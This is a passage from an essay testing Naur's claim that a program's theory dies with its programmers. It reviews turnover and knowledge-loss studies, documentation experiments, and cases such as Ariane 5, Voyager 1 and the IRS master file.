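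However, the test was easier than Naur's. Eleven of the systems had fewer than 10,000 lines, and eight had a single active developer. The developers helped to judge their own answers, so one who misremembered a file's intent might not have noticed the mistake. The questions also covered little of the reasoning behind the code. The payroll programmer could get full marks for saying that a file calculates deductions, even if she had forgotten why the council rejected a separate deduction for the street cleaners. No one had to respond to a new request either, which Naur would have regarded as the real test.

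### Do departures lead to more defects?

If programmers take something important with them when they leave, the software might get worse. In 2010 Audris Mockus looked for this effect in one large project. Aranda (2011), in *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software*, reports that customers were more likely to find defects in code from parts of the organisation that people had recently left. Newcomers made no apparent difference, perhaps because they began with simple tasks. The code's technical complexity mattered most, but Mockus's measures of organisational change still explained over 20 percent of the variation in how prone code was to faults.

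Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015), in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects*, repeated the study on Google's Chrome browser, using directories of files rather than single files. Directories with more co-owners had more defects. They also had more arrivals and departures, because more people worked on them. For example, a directory that loses four of its 40 developers has more departures than one that loses two of five, but loses a much smaller share of its team. After adjusting for the number of co-owners, the researchers found that both departures and arrivals were associated with fewer defects.

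They had not expected this. One possible explanation is that people move on when work is finished and the code is stable, but this is unlikely to be the full explanation because the analysis also accounted for how much each directory had changed.

*Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software* (Foucault, Palyart and colleagues, 2015) divided five open-source projects into modules, identified 719 bug fixes by hand, and measured how much code newcomers, leavers and long-standing developers had changed in each module. Modules where newcomers to the project had been more active needed more bug fixes for their size, and this link was clear in three of the five projects. The earlier activity of people who had since left the project had no significant link to bug fixes.

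Yet in four of the five projects, modules where the long-standing developers had been busy also needed more fixes, so newcomers may have been working where everybody was working. Foucault and colleagues tried to separate the two effects statistically and could not. They also found that at least 80 percent of a project's developers at any time were newcomers or leavers, so many of those who left must have been there only briefly.

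Mockus linked defects to programmers who left, and Foucault and colleagues linked them to newcomers, but Donadelli and colleagues associated both groups with fewer defects. I can't say from these results whether departures cause defects in general.

Defects may also be the wrong measure, because Naur worried mainly about the slow ruin of a program's structure, which took about ten years in his compiler example. Even a firm link between departures and defects would not help decide between the weak and strong forms of his claim, since both imply trouble when people leave and the documents are incomplete.

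### Estimating the knowledge at risk

Another approach is to estimate how much of a program nobody on the team knows any more. Rigby, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*, adapted a method that banks use to estimate how much money they could lose in a bad period. They applied it to Chrome and to a project at the telecommunications company Avaya. Nassif and Robillard, in *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects* (2017), describe the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

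1. Divide the project's version history into quarters, and merge any accounts that belong to the same person.
2. For each quarter, assign every line of code to the developer who last changed it.
3. Treat a developer as having left after her last recorded change. Ignore the most recent year, so that everyone who counts as gone has been absent for at least a year.
4. Call a file abandoned if people who have left account for at least 90 percent of its lines.
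5. Count the files that become abandoned in each quarter. This is the quarter's knowledge loss.
6. From these counts, estimate the loss that only the worst 5 percent of quarters would reach. This is the knowledge at risk. The average loss in those worst quarters is the expected shortfall.

At Avaya, Rigby and colleagues found an average loss of 209 files a quarter, a knowledge at risk of 642 files and an expected shortfall of 797 files, almost four times the average loss. For Chrome, the figures were 194, 444 and 709. Planning for the average loss would therefore leave a manager badly unprepared for a bad quarter.

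The estimates for bad quarters are shaky, though. A quarter in the worst 5 percent occurs once in 20 quarters on average, but Rigby and colleagues had only eight quarters of data for Avaya and 17 for Chrome, so they had to fit a smooth curve to these points and read the extreme values from it. When Nassif and Robillard repeated the work on Chrome over a different period, they found a knowledge at risk of 682 files instead of 444, but nearly the same expected shortfall. Across eight open-source projects, including Chrome, the expected shortfall ranged from about twice the average loss to more than 11 times.

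Nassif and Robillard also found that in seven of the eight projects, at least a quarter of the abandoned files stayed abandoned for two years or more. This may do no harm as long as nobody needs to change the files, which is also why Naur thought a program's death could go unnoticed.

Both teams then simulated the same number of departures but chose at random who left. The simulated losses were generally larger than the real ones. Perhaps the developers who have contributed most to a project are less likely to leave it.

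### What happens when reviewers count

In many projects, a colleague reads and comments on each change before it becomes part of the program. Rigby and colleagues' method does not count what these reviewers learn. In *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation*, Hajari, Malmir and colleagues (2023) used a different measure, on which a file is at risk if at most one active developer knows it. Across five large projects, an average of 80 percent of files were at risk when only people who had changed a file counted as knowing it, and 33 percent when reviewers counted too.

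The projects were identical in both calculations. The truth may lie somewhere between the two results, since a reviewer can learn a lot from reading a change closely, but Hajari and colleagues also counted someone who had merely approved a change as knowing every file it touched. They did exclude changes to 100 or more files, reasoning that nobody could fully take them in.

They also simulated different ways of choosing reviewers. Picking people who knew little about the files was meant to spread knowledge, but it raised the number of files at risk by 72 percent because many of these people soon left. A better method picked people who were likely to stay when few people knew the files, and otherwise picked experts who weren't too busy. It cut the number of files at risk by about 28 percent and slightly increased the reviewers' expertise. These gains depend on the assumption that reviewing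 a file is enough to know it.

### Why authorship is a poor measure of theory

Naur's theory is an understanding of why a program's text is as it is, while version histories record who changed the text. These histories appeal to researchers because they cover every line of a program and are easy to search, and they do give some indication of what developers know. Krüger and colleagues found that developers felt more familiar with files in which they had written more of the lines.

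Suppose the payroll programmer was the last to change 95 of the 100 lines in the file that contains the rule about department 41. When she retires, the file counts as abandoned. If a newcomer then tidies the spacing on ten of her lines, her share falls to 85 percent and the file no longer counts as abandoned, though the newcomer has learned nothing about the settlement. A colleague who sat in on the union negotiations but never touched the code counts as knowing nothing.

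The method also assumes that people remember everything until they leave and that nobody can reach them afterwards. Robillard's interviews contradict both assumptions. Because the method treats each file separately, it misses knowledge of how the files work together, the kind of knowledge that the developers in Krüger and Hebig's study all thought important to remember.

Ten years on, Naur's compiler would probably have passed the test, even though its current programmers' additions had made its original structure ineffective. The whole program would have counted as safe if those programmers had been the last to change just over a tenth of the lines in each file.

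## How much can documents and handovers pass on?

Researchers can test what documents pass on by giving them to only some maintainers and asking everyone to change the same program. Eirik Tryggeseth of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology did this in 1997 with more than 30 people and about 2,700 lines of uncommented C++. Everyone received the code, some sample input and output, a presentation and a demonstration. Half also received the requirements specification, the design documents, a test report and the user manual. Everyone had to work out how to meet a change request and write their solution in pseudocode, an informal outline of a program.

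HCi, a company that sells documentation services, reports that people without documents took 21.5 percent longer to understand the code than people with them. Those with documents also understood the system better and designed better changes. In *The Impact of UML Documentation on Software Maintenance*, Arisholm, Briand and colleagues (2005) put the time saved at about 20 percent and report that the most skilled maintainers gained the most.

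The documents were useful, especially to people who already knew a lot, but they cut the time newcomers needed to understand the program by only about a fifth. A programmer who had the theory of the program would presumably have needed very little time. Designing a change is closer to what Naur meant by understanding a program than answering questions about code is, although one change in pseudocode is a small sample of a maintainer's work.

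### Labels and diagrams

A design pattern is a standard solution to a common design problem, with a name that programmers learn. In the Observer pattern, for example, several displays register with a piece of data so that they can update when it changes. In *Two Controlled Experiments Assessing the Usefulness of Design Pattern Information*, Prechelt, Unger and colleagues (1997) took two small, thoroughly commented programs and added between 10 and 22 lines naming the patterns in them. One program stored text in a tree, and the other was a phone book that showed its entries in several views. Students had to add features such as a new calculation on the tree or a new view of the phone book.

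The researchers tested 74 students in Karlsruhe, who wrote their answers on paper, and 22 in St. Louis, who worked at computers. Each student received two programs, one with the pattern comments and one without. Some of the St. Louis students gave up, so the numbers there are very small.

| Program and place | Correct, with pattern comments | Correct, without | Average minutes, with | Average minutes, without |
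|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, Karlsruhe | 15 of 38 | 7 of 36 | 58.0 | 52.2 |
| Tree, St. Louis | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 52.1 | 67.5 |
| Phone book, Karlsruhe | 17 of 36 | 15 of 38 | 51.5 | 57.9 |
| Phone book, St. Louis | 1 of 6 | 1 of 7 | 64.1 | 62.7 |

In the first three rows, the pattern comments improved either correctness or speed. The phone book was too hard for the St. Louis students, who had never programmed an Observer.

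The Karlsruhe students took longer over the tree when they had the comments. Prechelt and colleagues explain that many of the students without comments had quickly produced wrong answers. When they compared the seven fastest correct students in each group, those with comments were faster, at 38.6 minutes against 45.4. However, in an earlier report, *Documenting Design Patterns in Code Eases Program Maintenance*, Prechelt, Unger and Philippsen (1997) instead compared the seven correct students with the best course results in each group and found almost no difference. The evidence that the comments saved time on this task is therefore weak, but the gain in correct answers is more convincing.

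A comment that says "Observer" is short because the reader already knows that design pattern. The Karlsruhe students had just finished a six-week course on such patterns. This kind of documentation might have helped group B in Naur's compiler story, which overlooked facilities that the program's structure already offered. The researchers also asked the students for the change that would leave the cleanest structure, the kind of judgement Naur cared about. But the students could often find that change by copying a similar class already in the program.

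Arisholm and colleagues tested diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for a program's parts and how they interact. They ran one experiment with 20 students in Oslo and another with nearly 80 in Ottawa. The programs, each roughly 300 to 350 lines long, controlled a cash machine and a drinks machine. All the students had commented code and a general description of the system. The tasks ranged from adding a button that returned coins to letting customers mix their own drinks.

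The diagrams made no clear difference to how well students did the easier tasks. In the hardest task that counted in Oslo, students had to make the drinks machine check whether it had all the ingredients for a drink. With diagrams, 89 percent got it right, against 46 percent without. In Ottawa there was no such difference on that task, but students with diagrams did better on the harder task of letting customers mix drinks, where the median student passed five of the 12 tests with diagrams and none without.

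The Ottawa researchers also worked out which parts of the program a well-designed solution would change, and counted the students' departures from it. On the hardest task, about 41 percent of the solutions by students without diagrams changed something they shouldn't have, while none of the solutions by students with diagrams did. This measure is close to Naur's distinction between extending a design and patching it, and newcomers did better on it with the help of documents.

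There are two reasons for caution. First, the researchers left out 11 students who had not handed in updated diagrams, because those students had probably not used the diagrams. They could not check the diligence of the students without diagrams in the same way, although the remaining groups had similar grades. Second, anyone can read all of a 300-line program, which is hardly possible with a 200,000-line system like the one in Naur's second story.

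Using the diagrams saved the students more than 20 minutes on the hardest task, but they then spent all the time they had saved on updating them. Some of this updating may have been useful to the students. In Oslo, only two of the nine students with diagrams used them to find where to change the code, and seven updated them after they had finished programming. Before the hardest task, the students had redrawn the drinks machine's diagrams twice, and Arisholm and colleagues suggest that this taught them the machine's design. If so, some of the benefit came from redrawing the diagrams rather than reading them, and a newcomer who inherits finished diagrams will miss it.

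*A realistic empirical evaluation of the costs and benefits of UML* describes an experiment in which professional developers worked on a real system over a longer period. The developers with UML diagrams did 54 percent better on functional correctness. Their designs were 56 percent better on the first task but only 7 percent better overall, a difference that could easily be chance. Perhaps the developers without diagrams caught up as they learned the design.

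Documents can also slow people down. The Shape of Code's *Performance impact of comments on tasks taking a few minutes* (2021) analyses an experiment in which the average task took 205 seconds. Documentation comments, which describe what a piece of code is for and how to use it, added about 30 seconds. Implementation comments, which explain how the code works, made no difference compared with having no comments. Tasks this short leave programmers little time to benefit from what they read, so the result may not apply to larger changes.

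### Writing down the reasons

A diagram of the payroll program could show that the rounding comes after the pension contributions, but would not normally include the union's objection to smaller pensions. Programmers have tried several times to write down this sort of reasoning too.

The American computer scientist Donald Knuth proposed literate programming in 1984. The programmer writes an essay that explains the program to a human reader, with short pieces of code among the prose in whatever order makes the explanation clearest. One tool extracts the code and rearranges it for the compiler, while another typesets the essay. Knuth wrote his typesetting system TeX this way and published the whole program as a book.

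Literate programming conveys well how the author thinks about the program and why she chose a particular method. It keeps the explanation next to the code, so a newcomer who opened the payroll program at department 41 would find the settlement there. But the author has to choose one order for her essay, whereas a theory, on Naur's account, has no order. She may also leave out alternatives that did not occur to her. In 1986 Knuth wrote a literate program to list the most common words in a text. Doug McIlroy, reviewing it, admired the explanation and then did the same job with six standard Unix commands. The comparison was a little unfair, because Knuth had written the program to demonstrate his method, but his essay had not explained why someone should write a new program for this job instead of combining existing commands.

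David Parnas and Paul Clements were more concerned with the finished design than with the programmer's train of thought. In *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It* (1986), they accept that nobody designs software in orderly steps from requirements to code. Customers don't know exactly what they want, and programmers discover important facts only when they are well into the work. Even so, Parnas and Clements advise programmers to write the documents that an orderly process would have produced, and to correct them whenever the design changes. They compare this to mathematics, where people publish a tidy proof rather than the confused route they took to find it.

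The fake history leaves out false starts, but Parnas and Clements want programmers to record the alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. For the payroll program, the document would explain why the council preferred rounding to a separate deduction, so a newcomer about to add that deduction would find the reason not to. This works only if somebody keeps the document up to date, and Robillard's interviewees often found that nobody had done so.

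Architecture decision records require less work. Michael Nygard popularised them in 2011 as short notes, usually stored with the code, each covering one important decision. A note gives the circumstances, the decision, its status and its consequences. If the team later changes its mind, it writes a new note and marks the old one as superseded, so the earlier reasoning remains available. In the payroll program's note, the consequences might include "The speed of repayment depends on the number of paydays." A newcomer who read that would see the trouble with monthly pay at once.

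However, the programmer can only write down a decision she notices she is making and a consequence she thinks of. The format therefore works well for choices that people discussed but poorly for things that nobody questioned. She would probably record the council's choice of rounding, which people had argued over, but perhaps not her assumption that street cleaners would always be department 41.

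In *Is a Design Rationale Vital when Predicting Change Impact?* (2000), Bratthall, Johansson and Regnell asked 17 people from industry and universities to plan changes to two complex embedded systems, sometimes with a document explaining why the system had its structure. The explanation was written afterwards, much as Parnas and Clements recommend. On one system, people with the explanation were faster and more often correct, but the results for the other were inconclusive. This is modest evidence against the strong form of Naur's claim, since readers did learn something useful about a design from its written reasons. However, the participants only planned changes, which is easier than making them and maintaining the result.

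### The Ariane 5 failure

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up less than 40 seconds after lift-off. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that was practically the same as on Ariane 4. It included a routine that aligned the rocket's two motion-measuring units before launch. The routine was useless after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, because on earlier Ariane rockets this allowed the countdown to restart quickly after a late hold. The feature had been used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it. The board had to guess why the engineers had kept it, and wrote that it was "presumably" because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

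The routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot be larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large. The conversion failed, and the backup unit shut down. The active unit failed for the same reason about a twentieth of a second later and sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke apart.

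The engineers had known that conversions like this could fail. They had identified seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three, including this one, unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent, and because they believed these three had either a physical limit or a large margin of safety. Several project partners had agreed to this decision, but the board found no reference to the justification in the source code. The volume of documents left the assumption "essentially obscured, though not deliberately" from outside reviewers.

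The board otherwise praised the project's documents as complete and traceable. This supports a slightly different version of the weak form, in which people do record their reasons but not where a later reader will look. A comment beside the conversion might have helped if it had contained the right information. "Large margin of safety" would only have reassured the next engineer, who needed to know that the margin depended on Ariane 4's trajectory. The original engineers might not have written that, because they lacked that part of the theory themselves. The board found that they had not fully analysed which values the variable could take after lift-off.

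No one had tested the unit on Ariane 5's trajectory either, and the partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification. The board told the project to identify the assumptions hidden in its code, to have outsiders examine the substance of the arguments, and to "give the justification documents the same attention as code". It did not report that the Ariane 4 programmers had left, so the failure is not clearly a case of program death. A programmer with a good theory of the software might have asked about the new trajectory, but many capable people reviewed the project without asking about it.

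Space engineers still have trouble passing on such lessons. In *Learning From Software Failures*, Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten engineers at a national space research centre and five people at other organisations where failures are costly. They found that similar failures kept recurring, partly because people took what they had learned with them when they left and partly because the documentation was fragmented.

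### Working beside someone who knows

Naur thought that newcomers must work closely with people who already have the theory. A survey by Pee, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2014), in *Mitigating the Impact of Member Turnover in Information Systems Development Projects*, bears on this, though it did not set out to test him. They asked 138 project managers about a recent project that had lost staff. The managers reported how many people had left and rated the project on its schedule, budget, features and quality. They also rated the team's use of three practices:

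- **Knowledge repositories** are shared stores of documents such as specifications, prototypes and records of problems.
- **Succession planning** means preparing someone for a particular job before its holder leaves, for instance by having her shadow him or work as his deputy.
- **Job enlargement** means rotating tasks so that team members learn one another's work.

On average, teams had lost 23 percent of their members. Projects with more departures did worse, but much less so if the team made good use of repositories or succession planning. When turnover rose by one standard deviation, performance fell by about 0.35 standard deviations in teams one standard deviation below average in succession planning, and practically not at all in teams one standard deviation above average. The same comparison for use of repositories gave falls of 0.30 and zero. Job enlargement had no measurable effect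 on the harm from turnover.

These results suggest that documents and personal contact both help, which fits neither Royce's confidence in documents nor Naur's insistence on contact very well. Job enlargement failed even though those teams did spread people's experience around. Perhaps doing a colleague's job for a month teaches less than doing it beside her. Pee and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that most of the teams had fewer than ten members and could not spare the time to learn each other's jobs.

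The survey is weak evidence of cause and effect because each manager supplied all the ratings for their own project, and managers whose projects had gone well may have remembered the documents and handovers more favourably. The managers also judged whether a project succeeded, not whether newcomers understood the software, and a team can deliver on time but leave its successors with a program that nobody can explain.

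Research on other kinds of organisation is also mixed. Galan (2023), in *Knowledge loss induced by organizational member turnover*, reviewed studies from many fields and found contradictory results on whether technical tools work better than personal methods. Workshops and informal learning seemed to suit complex knowledge, while databases and standard procedures suited knowledge people could already put into words, provided there was guidance on how to use it. Galan also notes a concern that departing staff may not want to share what they know in exit interviews or on video. An organisation that waits until their last week to ask may therefore learn very little.

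Outsourcing is a harder test, because a whole system can pass to people in another company and country. In *Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs between Software Projects Offshored to India*, Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl (2008) studied six projects that a German financial institution had moved to Indian suppliers. The client paid extra for specifying requirements, transferring knowledge, and controlling and coordinating the work. These costs were much higher when the supplier needed to know about the client's own processes and systems than when general knowledge was enough. A supplier's earlier work for the client reduced the extra costs but did not remove the whole difference. This mainly supports the intermediate claim that passing on a theory is possible but expensive. It also fits Naur's view that the difficulty lies in how a program relates to the particular part of the world it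 deals with.

Personal teaching also takes up the time of the people who know the system best. Sim and Holt interviewed four newcomers to a software project for *The Ramp-Up Problem in Software Projects* (1998) and concluded that mentoring was effective but inefficient for this reason. Four people are far too few to show that newcomers need a mentor. To test Naur's "must", researchers would have to compare newcomers who had good documents and a mentor with newcomers who had only the documents, and give both groups the same time to learn.

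Naur's compiler story suggests a less demanding arrangement, in which newcomers send their proposals to the original programmers for review. The payroll programmer could work this way in her last six months. Her successor would handle every request first, and she would only correct his work. He would learn which of his changes looked right to him but were wrong, and they could both write those cases down. She could hardly have written the same notes on her own, because neither would know beforehand what he would misunderstand.

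### What documents carry well and badly

The experimental evidence that documents help is strongest for structure. Newcomers with diagrams or pattern names found the right place for a change more reliably, at least in small programs and when they already knew the notation. Documents also seem able to convey particular reasons, such as the union settlement, if somebody records them and a reader finds them at the right moment. Losing knowledge of this kind supports only the weak form of Naur's claim.

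Documents are a poor way to pass on assumptions that their writers haven't noticed, and diligence can't entirely fix that. A colleague can do better because she can answer questions she didn't expect. But she can only answer from what she knows, and the Ariane engineers had not worked out how their variable behaved in flight.

None of these experiments was the test that the strong form requires, in which strangers learn a large program from its documents alone and then face an unexpected request. The experiment with students in Ottawa came closest, but the researchers judged the students' designs against a list of acceptable solutions. In a real system, the original programmers might have had a good reason to reject every solution on such a list.

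## Can a new team revive a program after its authors have gone?

When the last payroll programmer retires, the council can ask a new team to learn the old program or write a replacement. Naur preferred a rewrite because he thought reviving a program was costly at best and impossible from the documentation alone.

### What would prove Naur wrong?

A single team that revived a program from its documents, without help from anyone who had worked on it, would refute Naur's claim that revival is "strictly impossible". Donald Knuth agreed with much of Naur's paper but did not accept this claim. Jimmy Miller, who writes about programming, quotes Knuth as calling it an "unproved assertion" and looking to better methods of documentation.

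Such a team could seem to succeed while having the wrong theory. A newcomer to the payroll program might guess that it drops the street cleaners' cents because the council once paid them in cash and didn't want to handle coins. Nothing in the program text contradicts this guess. But because the council now pays by bank transfer, she would delete the rule as obsolete, and the repayments would stop. A fair test would have to include changes that expose a wrong guess, and somebody who knew the right answers would have to mark it.

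Naur's statement that revival is "at best costly" is harder to test because he doesn't say what he is comparing it with. One sensible comparison is with the original programmers' cost of making the same changes. If new teams could usually match that cost a few weeks after taking over a dead program, he would be wrong. To test his advice to start afresh, a researcher would need many similar dead programs, with some teams reviving them and others rewriting them. Few organisations would pay for that, so the evidence has to come from programs that people revived or replaced for their own reasons.

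### Open-source projects that lost their main developers

A project's truck factor is the smallest number of people whose loss would put it in serious trouble. The name comes from the idea that a truck might hit them. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) estimated the truck factor of 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

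They first scored each developer's authorship of each file, based on whether she had created it and how many changes she had made to it compared with everyone else. The developer with the highest score was the file's main author, though a file could have more than one. The truck factor was the size of the smallest group of developers who together were main authors of at least half the files. It was 1 in 57 percent of the projects and 2 in another 25 percent.

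Avelino and colleagues repeated the calculation for each year of a project's life. They counted a developer as gone if her last change came at least a year before the project's most recent one. They classed a project as abandoned once everyone in its main group had gone, and as surviving if at least one new person later joined that group.

By this measure, 315 projects lost all their main developers and 128 of them (41 percent) survived, usually because one person took over. People who had contributed before the loss took over 52 percent of the survivors, newcomers 41 percent, and a mixture of the two the remaining 7 percent. Newcomers alone therefore revived about 52 projects, or about one in six of the 315.

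Many of those newcomers could probably ask somebody about the program, so the 52 revivals are weaker evidence against Naur's claim of impossibility than they would be if the newcomers had only the code and documents. Avelino and colleagues wrote to the people who had taken over and received 33 replies. Of the 29 who answered a question about what had helped, 12 mentioned friendly and active owners or members, the most common answer. One developer called the existing maintainer's responsiveness "the key factor". A main developer who has stopped changing the code may still answer email, like the retired developer in Robillard's interviews who left his contact details.

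More than half of the respondents had also used the program themselves. A user may know nothing about the code, but she knows what the program is for and what people expect of it, and she didn't learn this from the documentation. This knowledge is a good part of what Naur says a programmer must understand.

The surviving projects were younger when they lost their main developers, with a median age of three years against four for the others, and tended to have shorter histories. Some projects may never have been dead. When Avelino and colleagues checked their one-year rule, they found that it would have wrongly counted 18 percent of main developers as gone. These developers had stopped for more than a year and then come back.

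Survival also doesn't show that anyone rebuilt the original theory. A newcomer could become the main author of half the files by replacing them with new ones, which is closer to what Naur recommended. In the median surviving project, 56 percent of all recorded changes came after the loss, so some of these revivals may have been gradual rewrites.

The 187 projects that did not survive are weak evidence for Naur's view, because nobody knows how many of them anyone tried to revive. Their users may have moved to a better program. The survey's respondents, who had all succeeded, mostly mentioned practical obstacles such as lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the main copy of the code. Three mentioned a lack of experience. The survey would not have reached anyone who gave up because they could not understand the code.

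### Is the danger a myth?

*Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study on 36,464 projects, most of them far less popular. Its results suggest that losing core developers is a critical issue for open-source communities, although its full title calls this a myth. Almost 90 percent of the projects had lost all their main developers at least once, and only 27 percent of those had found new ones.

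The large difference from the first study, in which 16 percent of projects lost their main developers, may come partly from how popular the projects were. The studies also seem to define abandonment differently. Avelino and colleagues counted a developer as gone only if someone else was still changing the project a year later, so a project that everybody left at once did not count as abandoned. Nourry and colleagues appear to have counted anyone who had made no changes for a year as gone. If so, their figures include many projects on which all work had stopped, which would lower their survival rate.

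In the larger study, the surviving projects were older than the others, not younger. Nourry and colleagues suggest that older projects have had time to gather users who might revive them for their own purposes. Avelino and colleagues had suggested that older projects were more likely to be finished. Both explanations are plausible, but neither study tested them, so a project's age is little guide to whether a new team can revive it. Nourry and colleagues also did not separate newcomers from earlier contributors, so there is no second study against which to check the estimate of one in six.

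### The repair of Voyager 1

On 14 November 2023, the NASA spacecraft Voyager 1, launched in 1977, stopped sending readable data. NASA (2024) traced the fault to a chip in the flight data subsystem, the computer that packages data for transmission to Earth. The chip had stored some of that computer's code. The engineers could not replace the chip from 15 billion miles away, so they had to put the lost code elsewhere in the computer's memory.

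The program was by then nearly dead in Naur's sense. Roeder (2024), in *Termination Shock*, reports that about a dozen people worked on the mission, many part time, and none was a flight-software engineer. Nobody remembered the details of the source code. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built the spacecraft, assembled a rescue team of specialists from its other projects and brought at least a couple of people out of retirement. One of them had first worked on Voyager before its launch. The project scientist had joined the mission in 1977, and its manager had prepared commands for the spacecraft in the 1980s.

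The team also had an archive of requirements binders from 1977, memos, hand-drawn circuit diagrams, and thousands of pages of handwritten notes on calculations and disputes within the office. In the notes, the engineers found instructions for a tiny routine that only confirmed its own presence. They later found a typed version, which made them more confident, and adapted the routine to read out the computer's memory. They learned from old memos that their predecessors had been afraid to bypass the software and write directly to the memory. They also had a copy of the memory from before the fault.

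The Voyager 1 rescue team could not test a repair on the ground. EEJournal's *JPL Software Update Rescues Failing Voyager 1 Spacecraft* quotes Jeff Mellstrom, who led the team, as saying that the programming language was documented but that development tools, test hardware and emulators (programs that imitate another computer) no longer existed. The team checked the new code "by inspection only".

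In early March 2024, the engineers sent a command directly to the memory, and a readout of its contents came back without the usual markers. They compared it with their saved copy and found 256 corrupted words out of 8,192, or about 3 percent. No free space was large enough to hold all the lost code, so two software engineers, aged 70 and 28, split it into pieces and updated the rest of the program to use the new locations. JPL had borrowed one from a Mars mission and the other from a mission to an asteroid. They worked from the circuit diagrams. In April, Voyager 1 began sending readable engineering data again.

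Hackaday's *The Computers of Voyager* (2024) describes asking JPL for a technical paper on the spacecraft's computers. The laboratory had no copy, and the Voyager engineers had never heard of the paper. They wanted to see it, but they had already made this repair without it.

The repair is impressive evidence of how much people can learn from old documents. Engineers from other missions learned enough to move code that nobody remembered in detail. It doesn't refute Naur's claim of impossibility, though, because the team had veterans as well as documents, and Roeder does not say how much each contributed. The task was also easier than Naur's test in one respect, because the engineers had to restore what the program used to do, which the saved copy showed them, and did not have to decide how it should meet a new demand. The memory holds only 16 kilobytes, so two people could study it closely,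 which they could hardly do with a large business system.

Suzanne Dodd, the mission's manager, told Roeder that however hard people try to write things down, "you can't capture everything that you've learnt". She may only mean that there is too much to write, though her remark sounds like the strong form of Naur's claim. NASA had observed in December 2023 that repairing the Voyagers often means consulting documents whose authors did not anticipate the problem. The repair supports Naur's view that revival takes a lot of time and effort. Engineers needed five months to recover the first readable data after one small chip failed, although they spent some of that time waiting up to two days for each reply from the spacecraft.

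### The US tax agency's master file

Old government systems are much larger, and their owners have tried to replace them. The Individual Master File, the official source of data on individual taxpayers' accounts at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), is more than 60 years old. Its programs are written in COBOL and assembly code, a language close to the machine's own instructions. The agency gave up on a first replacement, the Customer Account Data Engine, in 2009, according to National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*.

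GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025) follows the second attempt, which began the same year and had cost $2 billion by September 2024. The date for replacing some of the file's main functions slipped from 2014 to 2023. In 2021 the IRS aimed to replace the whole file by 2030, but by January 2023 it had suspended two essential projects and had no completion date. It later set a target of 2028, but in March 2025 it paused all its modernization programs to reconsider its priorities.

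One of the IRS's main projects was converting its old assembly code into Java, according to *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project’s Estimation Methodology Aligns with Best Practices* (2022), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). The old code was therefore a source of requirements for the new program, contrary to Naur's advice to discard the old text.

A good conversion takes more than knowledge of the two languages. In its description of the project, the IRS explains that the old system needs two programs to post transactions, settle accounts and decide whether to send refunds or notices, because each program can handle only one part of one account at a time. The Java version has no such limit. An engineer who did not know the reason for the split might assume that tax law required it and reproduce it in Java. The IRS knew the reason and had written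 it down, so this part of the theory had survived and could be put into words.

The project did make some progress. Nextgov/FCW (2024) reported that the agency had postponed the switch to the new processing engine until after the 2025 tax season, and the agency then put the engine into use. More work remains, and hundreds of other IRS applications depend on the master file. Government Executive's *IRS lacks transparent plans to leverage tech* (2026) reports that GAO was still waiting for details of the new modernization plan more than a year after the pause.

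Meanwhile the IRS lost more than 2,600 of its IT employees, or 31 percent, between January and December 2025. In Bloomberg Government's *GAO Finds IRS Could Improve Staffing, ERC Administration*, a GAO official says that the IRS could not easily replace the senior IT staff who had left, and that junior staff had to do their work. In August 2026, the government technology site MeriTalk reported that another GAO review had found that the loss of experienced staff delayed updates to the systems that process paper tax returns. The experienced staff who left bought technology rather than programming it, so the delay is only weak evidence that the agency has lost the theory of its software.

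### Is it better to start again?

The American government's experience gives little support to Naur's view that rewriting a program need not cost more than reviving it. In June 2019 GAO named the ten federal legacy systems most in need of modernization. By February 2025 agencies had finished modernizing only three of them, according to MeriTalk, and one of the other seven had no planned completion date.

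The sample is biased because GAO was looking for systems in serious trouble, and modernization does not always mean a rewrite. At the IRS, changes of plan caused some of the delay and could have delayed a revival just as easily. Nobody knows what it would have cost to train a new team to maintain the old master file instead. Still, anyone who tells a large organisation that starting afresh will be cheap should have better evidence than Naur offered.

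His advice also assumes that the new team can find out what problem the program is supposed to solve. Suppose the council discards its payroll program and gives a new team the written requirements, which say that everyone receives their pay every two weeks, to the cent. The team writes a clean program that does exactly this. It leaves out the odd line about department 41, which was the old program's only trace of the council's agreement with the union. The street cleaners get a little more money, their debt stops falling, and the council has broken the agreement without knowing it.

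The team could protect itself by running both programs side by side for a few paydays. The totals for department 41 would differ by about $100 each time, and someone would ask why. But this method finds only the requirements that come up during the trial. If the old program had a special rule for an extra payday at Christmas, a trial in June would miss it. Comparing totals also doesn't explain why they differ. If nobody on the council or in the union remembered the settlement, the team would have to either drop the rule or copy it without understanding it.

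A careful rewrite therefore includes some of the work of a revival, because the new team has to study the old program to learn what the new one must do. This reduces the saving Naur hoped for. His advice to rewrite makes more sense for a small program whose users can explain everything they need, or for one whose rules are in a public document that is easier to read than the code. Cost aside, he had a good reason for the advice, because people who write a program themselves are more likely to end up with its theory.

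Converting old code line by line gives up much of that advantage. If engineers translate a rule into Java without knowing why it is there, they get a newer program that they understand no better than the old one. The IRS should find it easier to hire Java programmers than assembly programmers, and its leaders hope that generative AI will speed up further conversions. But when Congress next changes the tax law, someone at the agency will have to work out which parts of the program the change affects, and will have far fewer experienced colleagues to ask.

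## How well do programmers understand code that AI wrote for them?

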